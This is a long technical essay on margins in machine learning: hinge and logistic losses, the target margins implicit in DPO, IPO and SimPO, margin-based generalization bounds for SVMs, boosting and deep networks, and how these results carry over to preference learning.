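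Researchers on support vector machines knew this limitation well. *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2007) proved that it is tied to one of the machine's attractions, its ability to ignore most of the training data. The paper derives what fraction of the data become support vectors as the data set grows, for a family of convex losses. If a loss allows unambiguous estimates of the probability of each label, the solution cannot be sparse. The hinge loss produces sparse solutions because it has a corner at the target margin. That corner is the minimum for every p between one half and 1, so the score does not determine p. By contrast, the blog post *Optimal Proxy Loss for Classification* notes that predicting the conditional probability minimizes both log loss and squared loss.

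The usual way to get probabilities from a support vector machine is Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999. It fits a logistic curve to the trained machine's scores on held-out examples, then uses the curve to convert scores to probabilities. This works in practice because a machine trained with a weight penalty and limited data doesn't reach the ideal minimum for every input, so its scores still vary with how clear-cut the case is. If every score were exactly 1 or −1, no curve could distinguish a 75% probability from a 99% one. Platt scaling can also be applied to a reward model trained with a hinge loss, with the same limit.

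Adding a target to the logistic loss also distorts the preference strengths, though less. With a target of 1 for every pair, as in SimPO, the lead that minimizes the loss rises from 1.10 to 1.78 for p = 0.75, and from 4.60 to 5.59 for p = 0.99. Stronger preferences still get larger leads, but the leads no longer equal the log odds.

For DPO, the logistic result translates into very large changes in probability. As Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, show, the ideal policy's ratio between the two responses is

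π*(chosen)/π*(rejected) = π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

With β = 0.1 and p = 0.75, the last factor is 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000. At the same β, IPO multiplies the ratio by only 12, and by at most 148 when the preference is unanimous. DPO has no finite optimum for a unanimous preference at any β, so the KL penalty that β is supposed to represent does not limit the ratio for that pair.

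The loss is usually computed on labels that appear unanimous. Chen and colleagues note that the vast majority of preference data sets have one annotator per pair or report only the majority's choice. The survey reports a small synthetic experiment in which DPO could overfit and IPO did not. Another option is to keep the logistic loss and change the labels. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trains a separate preference model, then trains the policy on its probabilities. With a label of 0.9 instead of 1, the loss is lowest at a lead of 2.2.

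The shapes of the losses matter most once the policy has moved away from the reference, where it starts. Tang and colleagues show that near the reference, smooth losses behave like the squared loss, with one term that raises the probability of the chosen response and another that keeps the policy close to the reference. The balance between these terms depends on the curvature of the loss at zero, so DPO with β = 0.1 starts out like IPO with β = 0.025, and at equal β the two methods regularise with different strengths. The hinge has no curvature at zero and doesn't restrain the policy until a pair reaches the target.

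### The reference policy as a hidden target margin

DPO appears in the table with a target of zero, but that depends on measuring the margin relative to the reference. Let δ be the policy's own log-probability gap, log π(chosen) − log π(rejected), and let δ_ref be the same gap under the reference. Then DPO's loss is

log(1 + exp(−β(δ − δ_ref))),

which has the same form as SimPO, with δ_ref as a target that varies from pair to pair. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show that if we divide this loss by β and let β grow without limit, it becomes max(0, δ_ref − δ). DPO is thus a smoothed hinge whose target is the reference policy's own gap.

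Nobody chose these targets, and many are negative. In the worked example, δ_ref is −52 + 43 = −9. The policy's gap of −2 exceeds that target by 7, even though the policy makes the rejected response more probable. When the reference already ranks a pair correctly, the target is positive, and the policy has to widen a gap that already favors the preferred response.

Chen and colleagues calculated how far the loss must fall before a wrongly ranked pair flips to the correct order. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, a pair with a reference gap of −9 flips when its loss reaches 0.34, and one with a gap of −47 flips only when its loss reaches 0.009. By then, the second pair's gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.009. They used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At the lowest validation loss, DPO had flipped fewer than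 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

Reading DPO as a hinge loss can mislead about the start of training. A policy copied from the reference already meets every target exactly, so it would learn nothing from a hinge loss, as Cho, one of Chen's co-authors, points out in the blog post *Continued musing on DPO*. The original DPO loss at that point is 0.69, not very close to zero as Cho writes, and every pair gets half the maximum push, whether or not the reference ranks it correctly. His conclusion that learning comes mainly from pairs the reference already ranks correctly applies to a variant in which the reference gap has its own, much larger coefficient. With the usual β of about 0.1, the push also changes gradually, falling only from 0.73 to 0.27 of its maximum as δ goes from 10 below the target to 10 above it.

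Yang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the negative targets. The ideal policy under reinforcement learning has the gap

δ* = δ_ref + (r(chosen) − r(rejected))/β.

If the reference favours the rejected response strongly enough, δ* is negative, and the best policy still prefers that response. In such cases, they argue, DPO and reinforcement learning have different objectives, because DPO keeps raising δ without limit while reinforcement learning stops at δ*. But that difference comes from the labels, not from the sign of δ*. If the labels occur in their true proportions, DPO's minimum is at δ_ref + log(p/(1 − p))/β. Under the Bradley-Terry model the difference in reward is log(p/(1 − p)), so this minimum equals δ*, whatever its sign. With one label per pair, DPO has no finite minimum even when the reference already prefers the chosen response. They are right that both methods can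 reach their optimum while the policy still prefers the rejected response.

They estimate that this happens for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and β = 0.1. In their estimate, the reward term adds only 0.20 to the gap on average, while the reference gaps have a standard deviation of 47. Such a small term implies that people prefer the chosen response 50.5% of the time, which is implausibly close to 50%. The problem would still be common if the true figure were 75% for every pair. The term would then be 11, and about 37% of pairs would be affected, assuming the reference gaps are normally distributed.

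It is harder to say how much these negative targets matter. Yang and colleagues add a positive target, γ(1/π_ref(chosen) + 1/π_ref(rejected)), to DPO. Taken literally, this would exceed 10²⁰ for a response with a log-probability of −50, so a usable version must rescale it. With reference policies deliberately trained on rejected responses, their method had a length-corrected win rate of 24–28%, against 15–17% for DPO. But they don't report DPO with an ordinary reference under the same judge, so the result doesn't show how much this training lowered DPO's win rate. A more direct test raised all the negative targets to zero and left the rest of DPO unchanged. With the ordinary reference, that version won 24%, against 34% for their method, which suggests that removing negative targets explains at most part of the method's gain.

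There are also reasons to leave these pairs alone. The gap between two whole responses depends partly on their lengths, and a policy may never write either response. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, it rose with the win rate early in training, but once the policy had moved far from the reference, it kept rising while the win rate fell.

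### Which losses developers use now

Recent open training recipes that train on preference pairs mostly use the logistic loss. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3, from late 2024, uses a version of DPO that divides each implicit reward by the length of the response. The institute's Olmo 3, from November 2025, also has a DPO stage, between imitation and reinforcement learning.

Much of the training for mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers now uses reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, learned to reason from rewards based on simple rules, such as one that checks whether the final answer is correct. Its training algorithm samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it needs neither preference pairs nor a target margin. In a later stage, DeepSeek also used reward models trained on preferences for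 helpfulness and harmlessness, which no rule can check.

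## Does a larger margin on training data mean fewer errors on new data?

For linear classifiers, a theorem connects the two. Take a weight vector w of length 1, so that the margin y(w·x) is the geometric margin, and suppose that no input x is longer than R. Draw n training examples independently from one source. Then, with high probability, every such w and every γ above zero satisfy

error rate on new data ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + c · R/(γ√n).

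Here c is a constant, and the new data must come from the same source as the training data. A further small term accounts for the chance that the training sample is unrepresentative. *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) credits this form of the bound to a 2002 paper by Bartlett and Mendelson.

The first term counts the training examples that the classifier got wrong or got right by a margin smaller than γ. The second is an allowance for overfitting. Training doesn't involve γ, so we can choose it afterwards. A larger γ raises the first term and lowers the second. The second term includes R because margins depend on the units of the inputs. Multiplying every input by 10 multiplies R and every margin by 10 without improving the classifier. If we scale γ to match, R/γ stays the same.

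The number of input features appears nowhere. To see why, consider how well a classifier could match labels that are pure chance. Give each training example a random sign εᵢ, and look for the unit vector w whose scores agree best with the signs. The average agreement is

(1/n) Σ εᵢ(w·xᵢ) = w·(Σ εᵢxᵢ)/n,

which is largest when w points along the sum. The best achievable agreement is therefore the length of Σ εᵢxᵢ, divided by n. When we square that length, the cross terms between different examples average out to zero and leave Σ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most nR². So the sum is typically no longer than R√n, and the best agreement with random labels is about R/√n. Relative to a required lead of γ, that is R/(γ√n). A million extra features matter only if they make the inputs longer. This is how support vector machines can generalise even with a kernel that maps the inputs into infinitely many dimensions.

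The bound is loose, though. For a γ fixed before training, a standard version has c = 2 and an extra term √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the probability that the bound fails. Suppose a spam filter has 10,000 training emails with R = 1, and 2% of them have a margin below 0.1. With δ = 5%, the bound on the error rate is 2% + 20% + 1.2%, or about 23%. If 8% of the emails have a margin below 0.2, choosing γ = 0.2 instead gives 8% + 10% + 1.2%, or about 19%. Reducing the middle term to 1% at γ = 0.1 would take four million training emails. Testing the filter on a thousand emails kept out of training would give a much better estimate of its error rate.

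Better proofs can't remove most of this looseness. If every training example has a margin above γ, the overfitting term improves to roughly R²/(γ²n), times a logarithm. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) proves a bound that covers both this case and the general one, and matches a known lower bound up to constants. The lower bound means that for given values of γ, n and the share of small margins, there is some source of data on which a classifier with those margins errs about as often as the new bound allows. A classifier with the same margins probably makes far fewer errors on real emails, but a formula that contains only margins and sample sizes can't account for this.

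### Why boosting kept improving

Boosting provided a harder test of the theory. AdaBoost trains a sequence of simple classifiers, often small decision trees, and combines them by a weighted vote. In each round, it gives more weight to the examples that the current vote gets wrong or only just gets right. If we rescale the voting weights to sum to 1, an example's margin is the vote for the right label minus the largest vote for a wrong one, a number between −1 and 1. Like dividing by ‖w‖, this rescaling prevents the margin from growing simply because all the weights are multiplied by a constant.

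In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) ran AdaBoost on a data set of letters of the alphabet. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five trees, the combined classifier made no training errors and had a test error of 8.4%. By the thousandth tree, its test error had fallen to 3.1%, even though it contained more than two million decision nodes and one would expect such a complicated classifier to overfit.

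Training error stayed at zero, so it could not explain the improvement, but the smallest margins had grown. After five rounds, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did. AdaBoost weights each example in proportion to exp(−u), where u is its margin before rescaling, so once every example is classified correctly, those with the smallest margins get the most weight.

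Schapire and colleagues also proved a bound for votes. For a finite collection of H possible trees and two classes, it has the form

error rate on new data ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + c · √(ln n · ln H/(θ²n)),

again leaving out a small term. The number of rounds does not appear. Their proof replaces the full vote with a small committee. Draw N trees at random, each with a probability equal to its share of the vote, and let them vote equally. If an example has a margin above 0.5 under the full vote, a committee of 150 trees gives it a margin below 0.25 less than 1% of the time. A vote of a thousand trees with wide margins is therefore nearly the same classifier as a vote of 150, and so is a vote of a million. There are far fewer possible small committees, so there is less room for overfitting.

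Schapire and colleagues acknowledged how loose this bound is. With 10,000 training examples, a million possible trees and θ = 0.5, the second term alone is about 27%, nearly nine times the test error on the letters. They based their case for margins on the observation that test error tended to fall as the share of small margins fell.

### Arc-gv: wider margins, more errors

If wide margins cause low test error, an algorithm that makes them even wider should beat AdaBoost. Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, put this to the test. He first proved a sharper bound for the case where every training example has a margin of at least θ, and then built an algorithm, arc-gv, that pushes up the smallest margin. It differs from AdaBoost only in how much voting weight a new tree gets:

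AdaBoost: ½ ln((1 + e)/(1 − e))

arc-gv: ½ ln((1 + e)/(1 − e)) − ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

Here e is the tree's edge, the weighted share of examples it gets right minus the weighted share it gets wrong, and ρ is the smallest margin so far. When e is 0.6 and ρ is 0.5, AdaBoost gives the tree a weight of 0.69 and arc-gv gives it 0.14. Arc-gv gives no positive weight to a tree whose edge is no larger than ρ, because that tree cannot help the examples with the smallest margin.

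Arc-gv did produce wider margins, but its test error was worse in almost every case. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete.

Reyzin and Schapire repeated the experiment in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* (2006). They used trees with 16 leaves, as Breiman had, but ran 500 rounds instead of 100 because arc-gv's margins were clearly higher only after the longer run. The figures are averages over ten random splits of each data set.

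| Data set | Smallest margin, AdaBoost | Smallest margin, arc-gv | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.61 | 0.64 | 2.46% | 3.04% | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 0.77 | 0.97 | 3.46% | 7.69% | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96% | 1.76% | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 2.04% | 2.38% | 6.70 | 7.39 |
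| Splice (DNA) | 0.42 | 0.46 | 3.18% | 3.45% | 6.67 | 7.12 |

Breiman's finding held up on all five data sets, and arc-gv's whole distribution of margins was higher, not just the smallest margin. But the bound also contains H, the number of possible trees. Breiman had tried to hold this constant by fixing the number of leaves. Reyzin and Schapire noticed that arc-gv's trees were deeper, and allowing greater depth makes many more 16-leaf trees possible. Arc-gv seems to have achieved its wider margins by using a larger family of trees, which is compatible with the theory. Arc-gv's individual trees also overfitted slightly more. On breast cancer, for example, their test error exceeded their training error by 4.1 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for AdaBoost's trees.

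This explanation fits some rows better than others. The large difference on ionosphere comes from test sets of only 36 examples each, so it amounts to about 28 errors against 12 over all ten splits. The result for digits 1 and 7 is much more reliable because it rests on 5,000 test images per split. On those digits, arc-gv made nearly twice as many errors, although its trees were only 0.06 levels deeper and overfitted by only 0.1 points more. That difference in depth seems too small to account for the extra errors.

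Reyzin and Schapire then controlled complexity more tightly by using decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. Arc-gv now had the higher smallest margin on three of the five data sets, but AdaBoost's average margin was two to four times as high on all five. AdaBoost also had the lower test error on four of them, though never by more than 0.7 points. So arc-gv had raised the few lowest margins by lowering most of the others. They found no base classifier of fixed complexity that gave arc-gv higher margins overall. Such a classifier would have allowed a cleaner test, because the theory would then predict lower test error for arc-gv.

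### Most of the distribution matters more than the minimum

Later bounds make clear why a few small margins do little harm. Write p for the share of training examples with a margin of at most θ, and A for ln n · ln H/(θ²n). A 2013 bound by Gao and Zhou is, apart from constants and the term for an unlucky sample,

error rate on new data ≤ p + √(p·A) + A.

With p = 0 this is Breiman's bound, and for large p it behaves like the one from 1998. Suppose 1% of the examples have a margin of 0.02, all the others have at least 0.4, and A is 0.01 at θ = 0.4. If we keep θ at 0.4 and allow 1% of the examples to fall below it, the bound is 1% + 1% + 1% = 3%. If we require every example to have a margin of at least θ, θ has to drop to 0.02. That makes A 400 times larger and the bound 400%, which is uninformative.

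Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011) had reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They proved a bound based on what they call the equilibrium margin and the training error at that margin, and showed that their bound is always sharper than Breiman's. In their experiments, AdaBoost usually had a larger equilibrium margin and a smaller test error than LP-AdaBoost, which uses linear programming to maximise the smallest margin.

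*Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) closes the remaining gap between the best upper and lower margin bounds for voting classifiers, except for extremely large samples. Its main change is to replace ln n under the square root with ln(e/p). For a million examples and p = 10%, this roughly halves the square-root term, so the gain is mostly theoretical. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2025) uses a new margin bound to show that a majority vote of just three large-margin classifiers achieves the best possible expected error for a booster.

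Even a tight bound can rank two real algorithms in the wrong order. *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) compared AdaBoost with LightGBM, a modern boosting program, using trees of the same size. On the Forest Cover data, AdaBoost had an average margin of 0.17 and a test error of 3.3%, while LightGBM had a margin of only 0.028 but a lower error, 2.9%. On two million simulated particle collisions, AdaBoost had an average margin of 0.075 and a test error of 27.7%, against 0.018 and 25.1% for LightGBM. LightGBM also had smaller margins and lower test error on the other two data sets. Reyzin and Schapire's explanation can't account for these results, because LightGBM's trees were as deep as AdaBoost's or deeper.

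The difference lies in how the trees vote. AdaBoost's trees always vote fully for one class or the other, while LightGBM's adjust the prediction slightly for most examples and heavily for a few. On Forest Cover, only about one prediction in 5,000 was close to full strength. If the first tree gets an example right at full strength and the next 99 leave it alone, the example's margin falls from 1 to 0.01, although the classification is no less reliable. Grønlund and colleagues therefore proved a bound that also measures how far the individual trees' votes lie from the combined vote. In a favourable case, it replaces the factor 1/θ² with 1/θ, which for a margin of 0.01 means 100 instead of 10,000. This bound ranked the two algorithms correctly on all four data sets. But they chose its form after seeing how LightGBM behaves, and they don't regard the match as final proof.

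### Gradient descent finds wide margins by itself

Unlike a support vector machine, a neural network often trains with little or no penalty on its weights. If the data are separable, training can lower the logistic loss just by scaling up the weights once a boundary makes no errors, so one might expect it to settle on any such boundary.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for linear classifiers something better happens. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights are

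w(t) = ŵ · ln t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the solution of the support vector machine that allows no violations. For almost all data sets the remainder stays bounded. The length of w(t) therefore grows without limit, while its direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier. The starting point makes no difference in the end, and neither does the step size, as long as it is small enough.

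This happens because, at large margins, an example's push is close to exp(−u). Suppose two examples have margins of 1 and 1.5 when the weights have some given length. The first pushes 1.6 times as hard as the second. When the weights are ten times as long, the margins are 10 and 15, and the first pushes about 150 times as hard. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary, called the support vectors, increasingly dominate every step, so the direction of w ends up as a weighted sum of those examples alone. This argument depends on the exponential tail, and losses whose tails shrink more slowly, like a power of u, do not lead to the maximum-margin direction.

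Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. After t steps, the training loss has fallen in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from that direction has fallen only like 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly halves the distance. The boundary can therefore still be moving when the loss is already tiny.

Soudry and colleagues illustrate this with an image-recognition network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the logistic-type loss on those images more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. As the weights grow, the network assigns higher probability to its remaining wrong answers, which raises the loss even as the number of mistakes falls. Stopping training when the held-out loss began to rise would therefore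 have produced a less accurate classifier. But most of the improvement came by epoch 400, when the training error was 0.07% and the held-out error was already 9.1%. The last 3,600 epochs lowered the held-out error by only 0.2 points.

The theorem doesn't cover this network, because it extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the pattern of active units no longer changes. It also depends on the optimiser. In a small example, Soudry and colleagues show that Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, reaches zero training error but doesn't find the maximum-margin boundary. Developers train most language models with variants of Adam. AdaBoost is instead biased toward classifiers with a wide margin relative to the sum of the voting weights.

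### Margins in deep networks

The problem of scale is worse in a deep network. In a ten-layer network with the common ReLU units and no offsets, doubling all the weights multiplies every output by 1,024 without changing any prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a margin bound that ignored the weights would be invalid, because anyone could make the bound as small as they liked by scaling up the network.

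Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, divide by a measure of how much the network can stretch its inputs. Each layer's weight matrix has a spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. If five layers can each double a vector's length, the network can stretch a small change in its input by up to 32 times, so a margin of 16 is worth about as much as a margin of 0.5 in a network that doesn't stretch at all. The product of these factors, times a correction for the detailed structure of the weights, gives the spectral complexity S. Up to logarithms, the overfitting term is then at most

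R · S/(γ√n),

which is the linear bound with S in place of the unit length of w.

"Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks" tested the idea by training a network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. A large network can memorise random labels but can't learn anything useful about new images from them, so training error can't be used to detect the failure. The distributions of raw margins looked similar in the two cases, but after normalisation the margins were clearly smaller with random labels. Normalised margins were much larger for handwritten digits, an easy task, than for CIFAR-10. The weights kept growing throughout training, but the normalised margins stabilised.

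Bartlett and colleagues used the bound for such comparisons and not to predict an actual error rate. Other researchers have turned margins into predictors without asking for a guarantee. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* — hereafter the

A 2018 paper estimates the gap between training and test error from the distances of training examples to the decision boundary, measured at several layers of the network. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the estimate correlated very strongly with the real gap. It worked best with normalised margins and a summary of the whole margin distribution instead of only the smallest margin, which is consistent with the boosting results.

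*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) reports a similar pattern for 100 image-recognition networks on a two-category version of CIFAR. Networks with lower test error had a larger area under the curve of their sorted, normalised margins. But the networks differed only in the size of their random starting weights, which may have affected both the margins and the errors. The result shows that margins can be used to rank such networks by test error, but not that widening a network's margins would make it more accurate.

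Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, object to the proofs of the margin bounds above. These proofs rely on uniform convergence, which means that they limit the difference between training and test error for every classifier in a family at once. The paper constructs cases in which gradient descent finds a classifier with a test error below some small ε, but any such bound is larger than 1 − ε. If the test error is below 1%, for example, the bound exceeds 99%. This is true even if the family contains only classifiers that gradient descent produces and that have low test error.

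Their linear example has a clear signal and a very large number of noisy features. The trained classifier learns the signal but also fits the noise in its training examples. Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives an equally typical sample, but the classifier gets it wrong because the fitted noise now counts against the right answer. A uniform bound has to allow for this sample, even though a fresh one would almost never resemble it. The objection concerns what this method of proof can establish. It doesn't undermine the measured correlations between margins and test error, or show that every practical network behaves like the constructed cases.

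The tight bounds of 2025 apply to linear classifiers and voting classifiers, so they don't settle whether a larger margin means fewer errors for deep networks. The evidence on deep networks supports using normalised margins to compare models more than to guarantee any one model's accuracy on new data.

### New data from the same source

A wide margin is a sign of low error on new data when it is wide relative to the size of the model and most training examples have it, even if some have much smaller margins. The bounds also hold only if the new data comes from the same source as the training data, a condition that doesn't appear in the formulas.

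A bound computed from last year's emails does not limit the error rate on emails that senders have rewritten to get past the filter. The spam filter from the first section, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, gives the email x = (3, 1) a score of 8 and a geometric margin of 1.6. If the sender removes all three uses of the first word, the email becomes (0, 1), its score drops to −1, and it gets through. The margin protects against any change to this email shorter than 1.6, but removing the three words is a change of length 3.

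## Do the generalization results carry over to preference learning?

### Infinite margins from single labels

When each pair has only one label, a large enough network can rank all the training pairs correctly, and the logistic loss then keeps increasing the margins. A support vector machine's weight penalty stops this growth, and DPO's β is supposed to do the same.

Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO, argued that β fails at this when the labels look certain. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) restates the argument. If the data contain only one comparison of two responses, the winner appears to win 100% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 100% preference means an infinite difference in reward, so the ideal policy gives the rejected response zero probability. A larger β doesn't help, because the ideal policy depends on the reward difference divided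 by β, which is still infinite.

Their example has two responses, A and B, and A always wins. The table gives the probability of A under the ideal policy when the reference policy gives each response a probability of 50%. The last column is instead for the case where 80% of people prefer A and the labels occur in those proportions.

| β | DPO, one label for A | IPO, one label for A | DPO, true proportions |
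|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% | 99.9999% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% | 80% |
| 10 | 100% | 51% | 53% |

At β = 1, DPO should give A a probability of 80%, but with a single label the probability goes to 100% if the label favours A and to zero if it favours B, which happens one time in five. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the correct probability for A is close to 100% anyway. The problem therefore appears mainly when someone raises β to keep the policy near the reference but the optimum doesn't move.

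IPO avoids the infinity because its underlying objective rewards the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. The KL penalty for the best policy is therefore at most 1, so its KL divergence from the reference is at most 1/β. DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can outweigh the KL penalty, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes.

IPO's loss on training pairs gives less protection than this. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss controls the ratio between the two responses in a pair, but not how far either one drifts from the reference. In an example from *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), the training pairs cover only two of three possible responses. IPO fixes the ratio between those two, but the policy can move almost all its probability to the third. If the reference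 gives that response almost no probability, the divergence can be arbitrarily large.

A fixed target also leaves some pairs in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues show that a policy with zero IPO loss still misranks a pair if the reference favours the rejected response by more than the target. With β = 0.1 the target is 5, so a pair with a gap of −9 under the reference has a gap of −4 under the trained policy.

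### What keeps DPO's margins finite

In practice DPO never reaches its infinite optimum. One reason is that many pairs share the same weights. If the model represents two pairs similarly and they have opposite labels, raising one margin lowers the other, so the best margin is finite, as it is when several people judge the same pair and disagree. Limits on the weights also keep the margins finite. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) caps the length of the weight vector in its convergence proof for DPO, which also caps every margin for the simple policies it studies.

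Training also stops after a finite time, which limits how large the margin can get. For a single pair, gradient descent with very small steps raises the margin from zero to u in a time proportional to u + exp(u) − 1. A margin of 1 takes 2.7 units of time, a margin of 5 takes 152 and a margin of 10 takes about 22,000. But in DPO these are margins in implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference. With β = 0.1, a margin of only 1 means the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. Training therefore has to stop quite early to keep the policy close to the reference on such a pair.

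Before DPO existed, researchers had already seen repeated training cause overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, so one response could appear in up to eight pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they switched to processing all the pairs for a prompt together. For DPO, Yang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Fisch and colleagues in which the implicit rewards overfit and tend towards infinity, often leaving even the chosen responses with almost no probability. In a milder case, Chen and colleagues' runs showed ranking accuracy still rising while the win rate fell.

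Many recipes therefore stop early. The main experiment in *Mind the Gap*, for example, used 1,200 steps of 16 pairs each from a set of 20,000 pairs, slightly less than one pass. A theory of DPO that assumes training to convergence describes a case that developers try to avoid.

### Bounds for linear rewards and for short training

The margin bound for linear classifiers carries over with little change if the reward is linear in fixed features, because learning from pairs is then linear classification of difference vectors. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proves a version in which each training pair has its own target margin mᵢ:

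error rate on new pairs ≤ L/log 2 + (2ΛR/n) · √(Σ 1/mᵢ²) + √(2 log(2/δ)/n).

L is the average training loss with those targets, Λ is the greatest allowed length of the weight vector, R is the greatest length of a difference vector, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. If every target equals m, the middle term is 2ΛR/(m√n), as in the ordinary bound. A few small targets can make the middle term much larger. If 99% of the pairs have a target of 1 and the rest have 0.01, it is ten times as large as when every target is 1.

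*Adaptive Margin RLHF* states that the theorem doesn't cover DPO-PoP, the DPO method it proposes. DPO-PoP changes its targets during training and allows some to be zero. It also uses the same preferences repeatedly, so its examples aren't independent. Ordinary preference data has the same problem. Nine ranked responses to one prompt yield 36 pairs, but these contain much less information than 36 pairs from separate prompts.

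*On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024; later published as *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, 2025) analyses DPO after a limited number of training steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. It studies a language model in which only the last layer is trained and each response is a single token. The frozen layers turn a prompt into a vector g, and the last layer turns g into a probability for every token.

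The data come from K concepts, such as risk aversion. Each concept has two clusters of Q training examples, one with prompts that express the concept and one with prompts that express its opposite, so there are N = 2KQ examples. The cluster centres are c + b and −c + b, where c is a unit vector specific to the concept and b is a component that all prompts share. The vectors c for different concepts are orthogonal. Within a cluster, every prompt has the same chosen token and the same rejected token, so there are no wrong labels.

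In this setting, the margin rⱼ of example j changes at a rate proportional to

(β²/N) · Σᵢ [1/(1 + exp(rᵢ))] · sᵢⱼ · (gᵢ·gⱼ),

where the sum runs over all training examples. The fraction in brackets is the logistic loss's push on example i. The factor sᵢⱼ is 2 if the two examples have the same chosen and rejected tokens, −2 if the tokens are swapped, and 0 if they have no token in common. The last factor measures how similar the two prompts are.

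Suppose the task is to answer "Yes" to risk-averse statements and "No" to risk-seeking ones, with no spread within clusters. If the shared component b has length 0.5, two risk-averse prompts have a similarity of 1 + 0.25, and each raises the other's margin with strength 2.5. A risk-averse and a risk-seeking prompt have a similarity of −1 + 0.25, but their preferred and rejected tokens are swapped, so they also raise each other's margins, with strength 1.5. If b were longer than 1, prompts from opposite clusters would lower each other's margins. This explains why Im and Li's theorem limits how often a token can appear in different preferences when the shared component is large.

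A new prompt's margin follows the same equation, so an analysis of the training examples extends to it. Im and Li prove that, under their conditions, every training margin lies between 0.03 and 1.1 with high probability at a particular stopping time. That time is proportional to K/β², so more concepts need longer training. DPO then ranks all the training pairs correctly, but some margins may be barely above zero. At a margin of 0.03 the loss is 0.68, compared with 0.69 before training.

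For new prompts from the same clusters, their simplified bound on the error rate is

2KQ² · exp(−Q^(1/4)/6).

This bound goes to zero as Q grows, but extremely slowly. With one concept, it falls below 100% only when each cluster has more than five billion examples. The persona data set in Im and Li's experiments has 500 per cluster, and the formula then gives about 230,000. They also prove a tighter version. The simplified result shows that DPO can generalise from clean, well-separated clusters, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how much data that takes.

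To test the prediction about K, they trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B on between 1 and 16 personas. The margins grew more slowly with more personas, on both training and test prompts. The theorem requires different concepts to have different sets of answers, but every persona in the task they describe has the answers "Yes" and "No", so the experiments don't match the theory exactly. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) adds that the weights change faster for behaviours that are easier to tell apart. Stopping training early therefore favours those behaviours, whether or not they matter most.

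### Does the loss need a target margin?

The standard logistic loss has a classical guarantee that holds without a target margin, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to DPO. If a model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by x, its accuracy is at most √(2x) below the best possible accuracy. For example, if the excess is 0.005, the gap in accuracy is at most 10 percentage points.

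The lowest possible loss here is the minimum over all functions of a prompt and two responses, and DPO may be unable to reach it. Wills and colleagues separate the causes: a small network may be unable to represent the right scores, limited data may lead to the wrong ones, and some preferences don't fit any scores. For example, if the log odds are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, any scores that fit both must give log odds of 2 for A over C, which means that 88% of people prefer A to C. If only 73% do, a larger network can't remove the error, because no scores fit exactly, even though everyone could agree that the order is A, B, C.

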